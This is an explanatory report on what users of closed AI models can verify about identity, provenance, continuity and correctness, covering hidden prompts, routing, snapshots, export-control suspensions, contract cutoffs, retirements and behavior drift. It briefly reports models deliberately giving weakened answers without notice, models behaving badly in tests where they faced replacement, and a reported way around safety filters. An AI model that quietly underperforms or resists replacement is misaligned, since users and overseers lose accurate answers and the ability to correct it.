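# Closed AI models and trust: what outsiders can verify and control

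## What users of a closed model cannot check

A closed AI model is one whose owner keeps the weights private. Weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how a model behaves. Other people can use the model only through an app or an API (application programming interface), which lets their software send requests and receive answers. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini work this way. The model runs on computers controlled by a provider, the company that answers the requests. The provider may not be the company that built the model.

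Users of a closed model receive an answer, often with a model name and, for API customers, a bill. From these alone they cannot tell whether the named model wrote the answer, what went into the model's training, whether the model will still be available next month or, in many cases, whether the answer is right. A provider could prove some of these things but usually doesn't, and outsiders can test some of them. Nobody yet knows how to establish some of the others.

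### Degrees of openness

Closed and open are the ends of a scale. Solaiman (2023) looked at systems that developers publicized between 2018 and 2022, and set out six levels of release in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*.

| Level | What outsiders get | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or an announcement | DeepMind's Gopher |
| Staged release | Larger versions over time | GPT-2, in four sizes over nine months |
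| Hosted access | Use through an app or website | Midjourney |
| API access | Use through software, sometimes with extra training on the customer's data | The original GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | The weights, with other parts (often the training data) held back | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | Weights, training data, code and documentation | EleutherAI's GPT-J |

The closed models people use today are at the hosted and API levels. A model has open weights if anyone may download and run it, whether or not its data and code are public. People often use "open source" for both of the last two rows, as Seger and colleagues point out in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023). This hides the difference between having a model and knowing what went into it. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists other ways to describe openness: as a score, as a yes or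 no, or component by component. The component view suits questions of trust best, because a developer who publishes weights but withholds data has opened only the weights to inspection.

Developers give several reasons for keeping models closed, including preventing misuse and protecting trade secrets. Anthropic writes in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* that misuse of Claude Fable 5 in a field like biology could be catastrophic, and a company that runs the model itself can filter requests, whereas people who download a model can more easily switch the filters off. Solaiman lists competition and intellectual property among the grounds for withholding training details.

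Parts of a closed model can be stolen through its API. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security research on hosted models, describes how one team recovered a layer of OpenAI's production models for less than $20. The team used log-probabilities, the scores an API can return to show how likely the model rated each word. Providers then restricted the feature, which also affected honest customers, who can use the scores to help test which model is answering.

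The last common reason for keeping a model closed is that the developer can withdraw it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes "structured access", the policy researcher Toby Shevlane's term for offering a model through a controlled interface so that its developer can enforce rules, monitor use and revoke access. A developer can't revoke access to weights that someone has already downloaded. Stability AI began by hosting its image generator Stable Diffusion before releasing the weights, but they leaked 12 days later.

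None of these reasons for withholding weights is, on its face, a reason to hide which model answered a given request. Whether they outweigh the case for publishing weights is a separate dispute.

### The path of a request

Suppose a housing charity builds a chatbot on a closed model's API, and a tenant asks it how much notice their landlord must give them.

The charity's software puts standing instructions, called the system prompt, before the tenant's question. It may also add earlier messages, documents it has looked up and the output of other programs. The provider can add text as well. The tenant sees only the question, and the charity does not see what the provider adds. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that OpenAI ranks instructions by authority. Neither users nor developers can override the rules at the top.

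APIs charge by the token (a word or part of one), so the bill gives users a rough idea of how much text a model receives that they cannot see. In October 2026, *Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026) asked dozens of models "What is today's date?" with no system prompt. GPT-4o was billed for 12 input tokens and Grok 4.7 for 1,247. Grok's surplus was the same on every message, which suggests a fixed block of text. Parikh could not see the text or tell whether it was added by Grok's developer or by OpenRouter, the marketplace that relayed the calls. Bills can also undercount. Four of OpenAI's GPT-5 models gave the correct date but were billed for only 11 tokens, so the date must have reached them in some way that the bill did not include.

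For safety filtering, Anthropic uses classifiers, which it describes as smaller AI systems that detect forbidden requests and harmful outputs. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the classifiers on the Fable models check every request and everything else the model reads, including files and search results. A blocked request may go to a fallback, a different model from the one the user chose. In Anthropic's apps, the user then sees a notice and a label naming the model that answered. API customers get no fallback unless they set one up; without one, the response includes a code for why it stopped.

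Those notices exist because Anthropic chose to show them. When it released Fable 5 in June 2026, it had also set the model to give deliberately weakened answers to some requests about building advanced AI, without showing users any notice. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that outsiders learned of this from a paragraph in a 319-page safety document. Anthropic said the limits affected about 0.03% of traffic. After an outcry, it apologized and made them visible.

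Anthropic explained that a visible safeguard takes longer to make robust because people can probe it, while an invisible one could be narrower and ship sooner (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*). That is a real engineering reason, but it also means that users had little chance of finding the limit themselves, because a safeguard that is hard to probe is also hard to check.

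A router may choose which model answers a user. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* describes a router that chooses between quick chat models and slower reasoning models, and a plan to send some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model regardless of which model the user selected. In September 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, wrote that switching happens message by message and that "ChatGPT will tell you which model is active when asked" (reproduced in Willison, 2025). That answer comes from the same system, so users can't use it as an independent check. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026), a study of how ChatGPT handles requests for help with surveillance, could not report the model version or settings because the public interface no longer discloses them, so it gives the dates of its queries instead.

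API customers get more information about how their requests were handled, but it is incomplete. *Model Routing as a Trust Problem* (Schmalbach, 2026) compared the documentation of eight platforms and serving systems as it stood on 29 April 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic returned the service tier that handled a request. Amazon Bedrock named the model its router had picked, and OpenRouter named the fallback model. No platform offered a portable record of the whole route behind an answer. Schmalbach proposes a "route receipt" that would provide one. It would help an engineer reconstruct a mistake, but a receipt written by the provider would still be the provider's own account of events.

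To cut costs, a provider may use quantization, which stores the model's numbers at lower precision and can change its answers. Parikh examined suppliers on OpenRouter and found that some declared 16-bit precision, some declared 8-bit or 4-bit, and some did not declare any figure. Their prices for the same open-weights model differed by a factor of up to thirty. Customers of a closed model usually see no precision figure.

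Customers can often choose a snapshot, a version of the model that the provider promises not to change, usually with a date in its name. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page presents snapshots as a way to keep performance and behavior consistent. Anthropic promises in *Model IDs and versioning* that the weights behind a model ID stay fixed, but adds that the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic, which turns the model's scores into words, can still change. So behavior may shift a little even if Anthropic keeps its promise, and customers have no direct way to check that the weights have stayed the same.

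Users cannot see much of the work behind a closed model's answer. The tenant in our example sees only "two months." Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* guide states that customers pay for these reasoning tokens but cannot see them, though they can get a summary and a count. In the guide's sample response, 1,024 of the 1,186 billed output tokens are reasoning. Anthropic and Google also redact or rewrite their models' reasoning, according to *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026).

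### Identity, continuity, provenance and correctness

A user who acts on a closed model's answer takes four things on trust: that the answer came from the model the provider named (*identity*), that this model will stay available and unchanged (*continuity*), that the developer has accurately stated what was used to train it (*provenance*), and that the answer is right (*correctness*).

Even if the provider could prove that the named snapshot wrote "two months", the law might still require three. If the tenant looked up the statute and found that two months is right, a cheaper substitute model could still easily have produced the same words. Neither check would show whether the developer trained the model on pirated law books, or whether the model will still be available to the charity in the spring.

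Parikh found an OpenRouter supplier that served Google's Gemma 4 under the name of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. The origin of Palmyra X5 is less clear. The company Writer sells it as its own model and has not named a base model, but its answers are closest to those of Alibaba's Qwen3 235B, and vice versa. This similarity is a reason to ask about provenance, but as Parikh notes, it does not prove that one model derives from the other. Evidence about a closed model's provenance comes mostly from what its developer chooses to disclose, which the Foundation Model Transparency Index scores.

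Zhou and colleagues give identity an exact form. Let M be the model the customer contracted for and S whatever actually serves the requests. Then for every request x,

D(S(x), M(x)) ≤ ε

S(x) and M(x) are all the answers that S and M could give to x, with the probability of each. D measures the distance between them, and ε is a small allowance for harmless numerical differences between machines. The bill must also equal the published price of the tokens the service really used. A customer who looks at answers one at a time cannot detect a breach of either condition. Models draw their answers partly at random, so judging a model from one answer is like judging whether a die is loaded from one roll. Hidden reasoning makes the bill even harder to check, because customers cannot count tokens they never receive.

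### Verifiable claims

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020) gave the field terms for discussing how to rely on evidence rather than trust. It starts with the example of aviation, where passengers board because of the technology, laws and institutions around flying, not because of manufacturers' publicity. AI developers had published plenty of principles by then, but outsiders could seldom tell whether developers followed them.

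"Toward Trustworthy AI Development" defines a verifiable claim as a statement precise enough to be false, whose truth can be shown to be more or less likely through evidence and argument, without requiring mathematical certainty. Its examples of developers' promises include "We will adhere to the data usage protocols we have specified" and a general undertaking to act in line with society's interests. An auditor could compare the first with records, but it is hard to imagine what would breach the second. Similarly, "every request to this model ID today ran on this exact file of weights" gives a customer something specific to test, while "we serve our best model" does not.

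A claim also needs an argument that connects it to the evidence. Brundage and colleagues borrow a scheme called Claims, Arguments, and Evidence from the nuclear, aviation and defense industries, where engineers use it to justify a system's safety. If the claim is that an API serves a particular model, the evidence might be a thousand answers that resemble the model's known answers, and the argument would be an explanation of why no other model would have given them. Most disputes over the methods for checking closed models are about the argument.

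"Toward Trustworthy AI Development" sorts the sources of evidence into institutional, software and hardware mechanisms. The institutional mechanisms, which shape people's incentives and what outsiders can see, are independent audits, red-team exercises in which people attack a system to find its flaws, bounties for reporting bias or safety problems, and the sharing of incidents. For software, it recommends audit trails, research into how models work internally, and machine-learning techniques that protect data privacy. The hardware mechanisms are chips with security features, precise measurement of computing power, and funding for academics to buy enough computing power to check industry's claims.

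Brundage and colleagues accept that developers have good reasons to guard trade secrets, personal data and systems open to misuse, but worry that those reasons also give developers an incentive to evade scrutiny. They propose giving an auditor privileged access to report on developers' claims while keeping their secrets. They also concede that some important claims cannot be verified, and that verification alone would not make developers act responsibly.

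Most strong evidence requires the provider's cooperation. Zhou and colleagues compared 50 defenses for hosted models. Customers or app developers could deploy 20 of them on their own, none of which were cryptographic or hardware mechanisms. Only one of the 50 lets a customer check alone that the service matches the contract. It statistically compares the service with a trusted copy of the weights, which customers of a closed model don't have.

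### Hashes, signatures and commitments

Where a provider does cooperate, the evidence usually rests on three tools from cryptography.

A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. The standard function SHA-256 turns a file of any size into 64 characters. The hash of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello" begins with 185f8db3. Anyone with the file can recompute its hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same one. A person who downloads open weights can therefore check the copy against the hash that the developer published. But a hash can only show whether two files are identical, not how similar they are. Quantizing the weights changes the hash completely, even if the model's answers hardly change.

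A provider can digitally sign a statement with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, which the provider publishes. If the provider signs "model A gave this answer at 14:03", the user can confirm that the statement came from the holder of the provider's key and that nobody has altered it since. The user still can't confirm that the statement is true, because a provider running model B could sign the same sentence, but the signature makes it hard for the provider to deny later that it made the claim.

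A commitment binds someone to data without revealing it. Say a developer takes its secret weights on 1 March, adds a long random string, and publishes a hash of the two together. In June it shows the weights and the string to an auditor, who recomputes the hash. If the hashes match, these are the March weights, and the public has learned nothing about them. The random string matters most when the secret is short. If the developer had committed to a plain "yes" or "no" without one, anyone could hash both words and see which one matched. The match does not show which weights the developer's servers were running in April. Showing that would require linking the published hash to the computation itself.

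## How access to a model is withdrawn

Users quickly notice when a model is withdrawn, though they may never notice that a provider has swapped one model for another. They usually can't prevent a withdrawal. Access ends in four main ways, which differ in who decides and how much warning customers get.

| Route | Who decides | Under what power | Notice | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government order | A government agency | Export control or other national security law | Possibly none | Negotiation; limited review by courts |
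| Commercial cutoff | The provider | Its contract with the customer | Whatever the contract sets | Negotiation, or a lawsuit for breach |
| Retirement | The provider | Its terms and retirement policy | Days to months | No formal one |
| Regional or account ban | The provider, sometimes under pressure from a regulator | Terms of use, or local law | Weeks for a region, often none for an account | A request to the provider to reconsider |

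### The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the general public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity program.

Three days later, Anthropic received an export control directive from the US government. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive ordered the company to suspend both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The government cited national security but gave no specific details of its concern. Anthropic switched both models off for all customers, including Americans, and kept its other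 models available.

An order about foreigners ended access for all users because it took effect immediately and Anthropic, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. Payment cards and internet addresses suggest where users are, but not their nationality.

A passport check at sign-up would not have solved the problem either. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's client advisory, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, points out that export controls can also cover people who reach a model through their employer's software. If an engineer from India uses a Chicago bank's coding tool that calls Fable 5, that could be a "deemed export", the legal term for giving a foreign national access to controlled technology inside the United States. Anthropic would see only requests from the bank. The firm describes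 the directive as the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier model (one of the most capable models available).

Anthropic believed that the government had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon researchers had reported a method that got the model to identify some software vulnerabilities. Anthropic tested other models, and several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities. The company called the order a misunderstanding.

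Shamir (2026), in *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe*, thinks it plausible that the government wanted to block Fable 5 for everyone and used export controls to do it. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, cites a Politico report that the administration had asked Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily and that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted. The two accounts are consistent, but neither proves what the government intended.

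Anthropic complied, objected in public and negotiated. A lawsuit would have been hard to win because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which governs the Commerce Department's export controls, exempts the department's decisions from much of the court review that other federal agencies face.

Before June, Anthropic had given an earlier model, Mythos Preview, to roughly 200 organizations, including the US government. Some of them still had access a week after the US order, including the industrial cybersecurity company Dragos and the network equipment maker Cisco, according to *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026). The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lost its access. Constantin concludes that the export rule, not merit, determined who kept access.

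The models came back in stages. On 26 June the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organizations, which Bove puts at more than 100 companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and on 1 July Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on its own services. The public had used Fable 5 for three days before the withdrawal, which lasted nearly three weeks. Customers who bought it through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud waited longer.

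Anthropic also changed the service slightly before restoring it, adding a new safety classifier that, by the company's own figures, blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Blocked requests go to the older Claude Opus 4.8. A software team that had tested Fable 5 on its own code in June would have needed to test it again in July.

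### The reaction in Europe

The European Commission objected within days. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that such emergency measures should not discriminate against partners (Bertuzzi, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's commissioner for digital policy, wrote that Europe was an economic opportunity and not a security risk. *EU-Kommission kritisiert US-Sperre für KI-Modelle* (News.at, 2026) also quotes Ralf Wintergerst, president of the German industry association Bitkom, who complained that Europe depends on the US government's goodwill for access to the strongest models. Gabriel Attal, a French presidential candidate, compared the shutdown to Iran's blockade of the Strait of Hormuz.

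European researchers agreed that the order was a warning but disagreed about how to respond. In statements collected in The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*, Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin argued that Europe must develop and run its own capable models. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute doubted that Europe could build a competitor to Fable 5. He would instead secure access through contracts, tied to investment in data centers and backed by credible threats in trade policy. Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen said a European competitor would lack large data centers and enough electricity.

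Shamir, an analyst at RAND Europe, also sees data centers as a source of leverage, since American companies are short of computing power. In a comment under the article, a reader makes the good objection that the June order bound a company, including its staff inside the United States, so it would have applied wherever the servers stood. European data centers might make Washington more reluctant to issue such an order, but they would not protect Europe if it issued one.

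The immediate damage was probably small. Shamir points out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which the article rates as comparable to Fable 5, remained available, along with open models a few months behind. Most European businesses did not need the best model, and public administrations had not yet built American models deeply into their systems. Cyberdefense was the main exception. A country that has spent ten years building its tax office around one American model would be in a much worse position.

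### OpenAI and Cursor

A provider can also decide that it no longer trusts a customer. Cursor is a coding tool that offers models from several developers. In August 2026, Elon Musk's SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor. SpaceX had already absorbed xAI, which develops the Grok models and competes with OpenAI.

On 28 August, two weeks after SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor, OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying Cursor on 12 November. OpenAI explained in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of service. It said that Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought Twitter, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI violated OpenAI's terms. The second complaint concerned distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another.

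The contract let OpenAI cancel within a limited time after Cursor changed owners. OpenAI gave the longest notice the contract provided for, 76 days, but would not supply new models in the meantime. Cursor's users could still have connected their own OpenAI accounts and paid standard prices. OpenAI was therefore only trying to stop supplying its existing models through a company it distrusted, not to keep them from these developers.

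Musk answered, "I couldn't care less," according to Shah and Kalia's *OpenAI to cut off AI models for SpaceX-owned Cursor*. Michael Truell, a Cursor co-founder who had become a SpaceX executive, was more conciliatory and said the companies were talking. He also said Cursor had treated OpenAI's platform as neutral infrastructure for years, according to Crowdfund Insider's *OpenAI Terminates Cursor Collab Following SpaceX Acquisition*. Within hours, Anthropic announced it would add computing power for Claude in Cursor.

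OpenAI never carried out the cutoff. It extended the deadline when 12 November came, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*, reports that the tool, by then renamed Grok Build, now offers the whole GPT-6 family. OpenAI said that the deal strengthens protections around the use of its models and their outputs. Neither company's users took part in the talks, but the long notice gave the companies time to negotiate.

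Other cutoffs have come faster. In June 2025 the coding-tool company Windsurf said that Anthropic had cut most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude models with less than five days' notice. OpenAI was reportedly about to buy Windsurf at the time, and Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, said it would be odd for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI.

### Retirement of old models

Providers retire most models to free up chips for newer ones, once most customers have moved on. A snapshot doesn't protect against this, because the provider has promised only to leave that version unchanged and can still stop offering it.

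Researchers took notice of this problem when OpenAI moved to withdraw Codex, an early model for writing code. On Monday 20 March 2023, OpenAI told users that it would end access that Thursday. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected in *OpenAI's policies hinder reproducible research on language models* (2023) that hundreds of academic papers would become impossible to reproduce. Without access, outsiders could not check a published result by rerunning the experiment on Codex, and running it on the model's successor would answer a different question. After protests, OpenAI let researchers apply for continued access, which kept some of the work reproducible but left the company to decide who could check it.

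OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without advance notice on 7 August 2025, the day it launched GPT-5. The people who objected were mostly ordinary users. Many were upset, and some described losing a friend or companion. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, restored the model to paying subscribers within about a day and promised plenty of notice before any future removal.

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, giving users 15 days' notice. OpenAI said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, but ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, so that could have been several hundred thousand people. They campaigned again, and this time OpenAI did not give way. The company kept the model in its API, where Parikh could still query it in October 2026. People attached to GPT-4o in the app could in theory have kept using it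 through the API, but few of them were software developers.

### Regional and account bans

Providers also exclude whole countries, sometimes in response to a regulator. At the end of March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country. It restored access four weeks later with clearer privacy notices and an age check. In other cases the provider acts on its own policy. In June 2024 OpenAI gave developers in China and other places it does not support about two weeks' notice that it would block their API traffic from 9 July.

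Blocking a country is far easier than blocking a nationality because internet addresses show roughly where users are. Users can disguise their location, however. Ownership is harder to check than location. In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies that are more than half owned by firms from unsupported regions such as China, wherever the companies operate. A startup in Singapore could therefore lose access if Chinese firms owned most of it.

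Bans on individual accounts affect the fewest people at a time and involve the least formal process. A provider that suspects misuse can suspend an account at once under its terms of use. OpenAI and Anthropic both let users appeal, but the appeal goes to the company that imposed the ban. A mistaken ban would disrupt the housing charity with the tenants' chatbot as much as a government order would while it lasted, without any minister complaining on the charity's behalf.

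### When the customer fears the vendor

The US Department of Defense has based a legal argument on the customer's worry about losing control. Early in 2026 it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers through whom an adversary might sabotage or spy on government systems. The dispute began when Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused to accept any restrictions on its use.

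The government argued in part that Anthropic could still influence its models after the military had come to rely on them. The military does not want a contractor who can object to an operation already under way. Anthropic denied in court filings that it could switch off or alter a model already running on the military's own systems. An engineer could in principle settle this by inspecting those systems. Concerns about future versions are harder to resolve, because a customer who wants a newer model has to accept whatever the vendor has trained into it.

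The courts have split over the designations. In August 2026, a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk (the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, November 2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, October 2026). The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November.

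In June the government relied on Anthropic's control over its models to get two of them switched off within hours, but in court it treated that kind of control as a danger. Both positions can be right, because a provider that can withdraw a model from criminals can generally withdraw it from an army as well, unless the army runs its own copy.

### Revocability as a safeguard

Developers defend the power to withdraw a model as a safety measure. Nobody can test a model against every possible misuse before release, so some dangers will become apparent only once people use it. If the developer controls every copy, it can then stop serving the model, add a filter for all users or ban one abuser.

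The June suspension shows that a developer can quickly withdraw access to a closed model. Anthropic received an order on a Friday evening and disabled a model deployed, in its words, to "hundreds of millions of people" that same day. When it had a better classifier, it could apply it to every user at once. A developer who finds a flaw in an open model's safeguards can publish a fix, but can't make people install it.

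The suspension may not have made anyone safer. Anthropic found that every model it tested could produce the one exploit demonstrated in Amazon's report. These models included Claude Haiku 4.5, a small older model, and Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese company that is not bound by an order to Anthropic. If that is right, the suspension did little to hinder attackers and took a good tool away from people using Fable 5 to defend their systems. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but the government published no evidence against it. Anthropic also says that government testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation judged both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

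Another weakness of recall is that a provider can't take back answers its model has already given. In the Cursor dispute, one Musk company had already trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models by the time OpenAI moved to cut off another. A provider also can't take back a list of software vulnerabilities that an attacker obtained on Fable 5's second day.

A provider that can withdraw a dangerous model in an emergency can also withdraw a harmless one for other reasons. In its notice to Cursor, OpenAI complained mainly about broken contracts. It also mentioned safety, because it felt a new level of responsibility for how customers would use its upcoming model, Astra, but it did not withdraw Codex to protect the public.

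Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments. It wants a process set out in statute that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts, and says the June order did not meet that standard. Publishing the details of a bypass could help people use it, so a government could instead show the evidence only to the developer and a judge. That would keep most of the safety benefit and make a mistaken recall easier to correct. The defense of revocability supports having an off switch much more strongly than it supports leaving the switch's use to the discretion of whoever controls it.

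### Notice, second suppliers and escrow

The simplest way to limit the damage to customers is to give them notice. Anthropic's policy is to give at least 60 days before it retires a publicly released model. That is enough time for the housing charity to test a replacement on a few hundred questions with known answers and fix what breaks, but it may be too short for a hospital that has to validate new software before using it on patients. A provider's promise of notice also doesn't bind a government, as Fable 5's users found.

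A contract with a second supplier offers protection even when the first withdraws access without notice. Truell said that OpenAI's models accounted for only 5% of Cursor's AI traffic (Hart, 2026, *OpenAI Terminates Cursor Model Supply After SpaceX's $60 Billion Acquisition*). Truell had a reason to play down the loss, but a product that already offers Claude and Grok alongside GPT can survive a cutoff better than one built on GPT alone.

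Switching still takes preparation. Greenberg Traurig advises companies to find every tool that calls a suspended model, directly or through another vendor, and to keep records of what they used instead. Before rerouting the work, they should check whether commitments to customers or industry rules allow the substitute. A second supplier may also not be enough. A European company that splits its work between OpenAI and Anthropic is protected if it has a dispute with one of them, but not if the US government orders both to stop serving it. It could still use an open model running on its own machines.

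Software buyers have an older remedy called escrow. The vendor deposits its source code with a third party, who releases it to customers if the vendor goes bankrupt or abandons the product. A developer could deposit a model's weights in the same way and publish a cryptographic commitment to them, so that the third party can check it has the right file.

Escrow would have suited Codex well because the model was old, its commercial value was falling, and researchers mainly needed to be able to run it again. Escrow would have done little for Fable 5's foreign users, because giving them the weights would itself have been an export. OpenAI would also be very unlikely to agree to release its weights to a company owned by Musk. For a dangerous model, release from escrow would remove the safeguard of being able to revoke access, since whoever received the weights could run them without the developer's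 filters. As a compromise, the third party could run the model for approved users without handing over the weights, though someone would have to pay for the chips.

Anthropic promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (November 2025) to keep the weights of every model it has publicly released, and of those it uses significantly inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. Its reasons included the loss to users who value a particular model and to researchers who want to study old ones, concern for the models' possible welfare, and tests in which models behaved badly when faced with replacement.

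Anthropic's promise to preserve retired models makes retirement reversible, but it gives customers no right to use those models, and outsiders can't confirm that Anthropic has kept them. The promise also lapses if the company fails, which is the event software escrow is meant to cover. Anthropic has gone further for at least one model. After retiring Claude Opus 3 in January 2026, it kept the model available to paying users of its app and, on request, through the API.

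## How a model changes behind the same name

When a provider changes a model but keeps its name, customers still get answers, rather than the error message they would get if the model were withdrawn. They may spend weeks wondering whether the product has got worse or whether they have just started noticing its mistakes.

At least seven kinds of change can cause this, and a dated snapshot reliably prevents only one of them.

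| What changes | Effect on answers | Does a snapshot prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Further training alters how the model responds | Yes, if the provider keeps its promise |
| Default reasoning effort | The model does more or less working before it answers | No, but API customers can often set the effort themselves |
| Hidden instructions | The provider edits the text that the model reads before the question | No |
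| Quantization | Lower precision shifts the model's scores for each word | Only if the promise covers precision |
| Routing | Another model answers some messages | Usually in an API, where the customer names the snapshot; not in an app |
| Safety fallback | A classifier sends some requests to another model | No |
| Serving faults | Bugs in the provider's software corrupt some answers | No |

A provider that promises to keep a model's weights fixed breaks that promise if it swaps in lower-precision weights. If it keeps the stored weights but does some of the arithmetic at lower precision, whether it has broken the promise depends on the exact wording. People who use a chat app usually can't choose a particular snapshot of the model.

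### The 2023 dispute over GPT-4

By the summer of 2023, many users were convinced that GPT-4 had got worse since its release in March. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, made the first well-known attempt to measure such drift. They put the same questions to the March and June snapshots of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, with the randomness turned down. These are some of GPT-4's results, from the revised version of the paper:

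| Task | Measure | March | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this number prime? | Correct | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Counting "happy" numbers, a digit puzzle | Correct | 83.6% | 35.2% |
| Opinion survey | Gave an opinion | 97.6% | 22.1% |
| Sensitive questions | Answered directly | 21.0% | 5.0% |
| Easy programming problems | Code ran as delivered | 52.0% | 10.0% |
| Questions needing several lookups | Matched the right answer | 1.2% | 37.8% |
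| US medical licensing exam | Correct | 86.6% | 82.4% |

GPT-3.5's accuracy on prime numbers rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. Changes this large aren't due to chance. Between March and June, 27% of GPT-3.5's answers to an opinion survey changed, compared with 2.8% when the researchers ran the March version twice and 7.0% when they did the same with the June version. Averages can also hide a lot of change. GPT-4's exam score fell by about four points, but 12.2% of its answers were different.

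GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell mostly because it stopped showing its working, even though the prompt asked it to think step by step. Its answers averaged 638 characters in March and about four in June, enough for only a yes or no. When Chen and colleagues stopped asking for steps, the March version scored 59.6% and the June version 51.0%.

Narayanan and Kapoor replied in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023) that a change in behavior is not a loss of capability. A model acquires its capabilities in its long and expensive initial training, which developers don't repeat. They then adjust its behavior with fine-tuning, much cheaper extra training that can bring out or suppress a capability. After such a change, a model may still be able to do a task but need a different prompt.

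They also found a flaw in the first version of the study, which had tested only prime numbers. When they tried 500 composite numbers, the March GPT-4 nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "composite". They concluded that both versions were guessing, and that the March version had scored well because every number in the original test was prime.

The revised study includes 500 composites, and a gap of 33 points remains. The choice of composites probably explains the disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor used only numbers with no factor below 30. Chen and colleagues drew from all composites, most of which are divisible by 2, 3 or 5, and the March version could spot many of those. So the March version seems to have had some skill on easy numbers, which the June version didn't show when it skipped the working.

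On programming, the revised figures support the critics. The June version had wrapped its code in formatting marks, which made the code fail when run unedited. With the marks removed, the share of problems the model solved rose from 52% in March to 70% in June. Formatting also explains part of the jump on the lookup questions. In one case the March version found the right answer but gave it in a format the surrounding software couldn't read, so the user got an error message.

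Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the distinction is little help to people who build on these models. Suppose the housing charity's software reads the notice period from the first line of the model's answer. If a new version opens with a polite disclaimer instead, the chatbot breaks, however well the model knows housing law. In Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, said that developers come to trust a certain behavior, and then it changes without their knowing.

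Both versions in the study were dated snapshots, so a customer who had chosen the March one would have kept its behavior until OpenAI retired it, which at the time happened after only a few months. OpenAI denied making GPT-4 worse to save money, and Narayanan and Kapoor found no evidence in the study that it had. Willison (2023) also doubted that GPT-4 had declined, but thought that "the lack of release notes and transparency may be the biggest story here."

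### Three faults in serving Claude

In August 2025, users began to complain that Claude's answers had become worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traced the complaints to three overlapping bugs in the systems that run the model, not to new weights or a deliberate change.

The earliest was a routing error that, from 5 August, sent about 0.8% of requests for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts, where the answers were worse. A routine change on 29 August made the error far more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong servers. A user sent to the wrong server once tended to stay there, so some customers kept getting worse answers while others saw nothing wrong.

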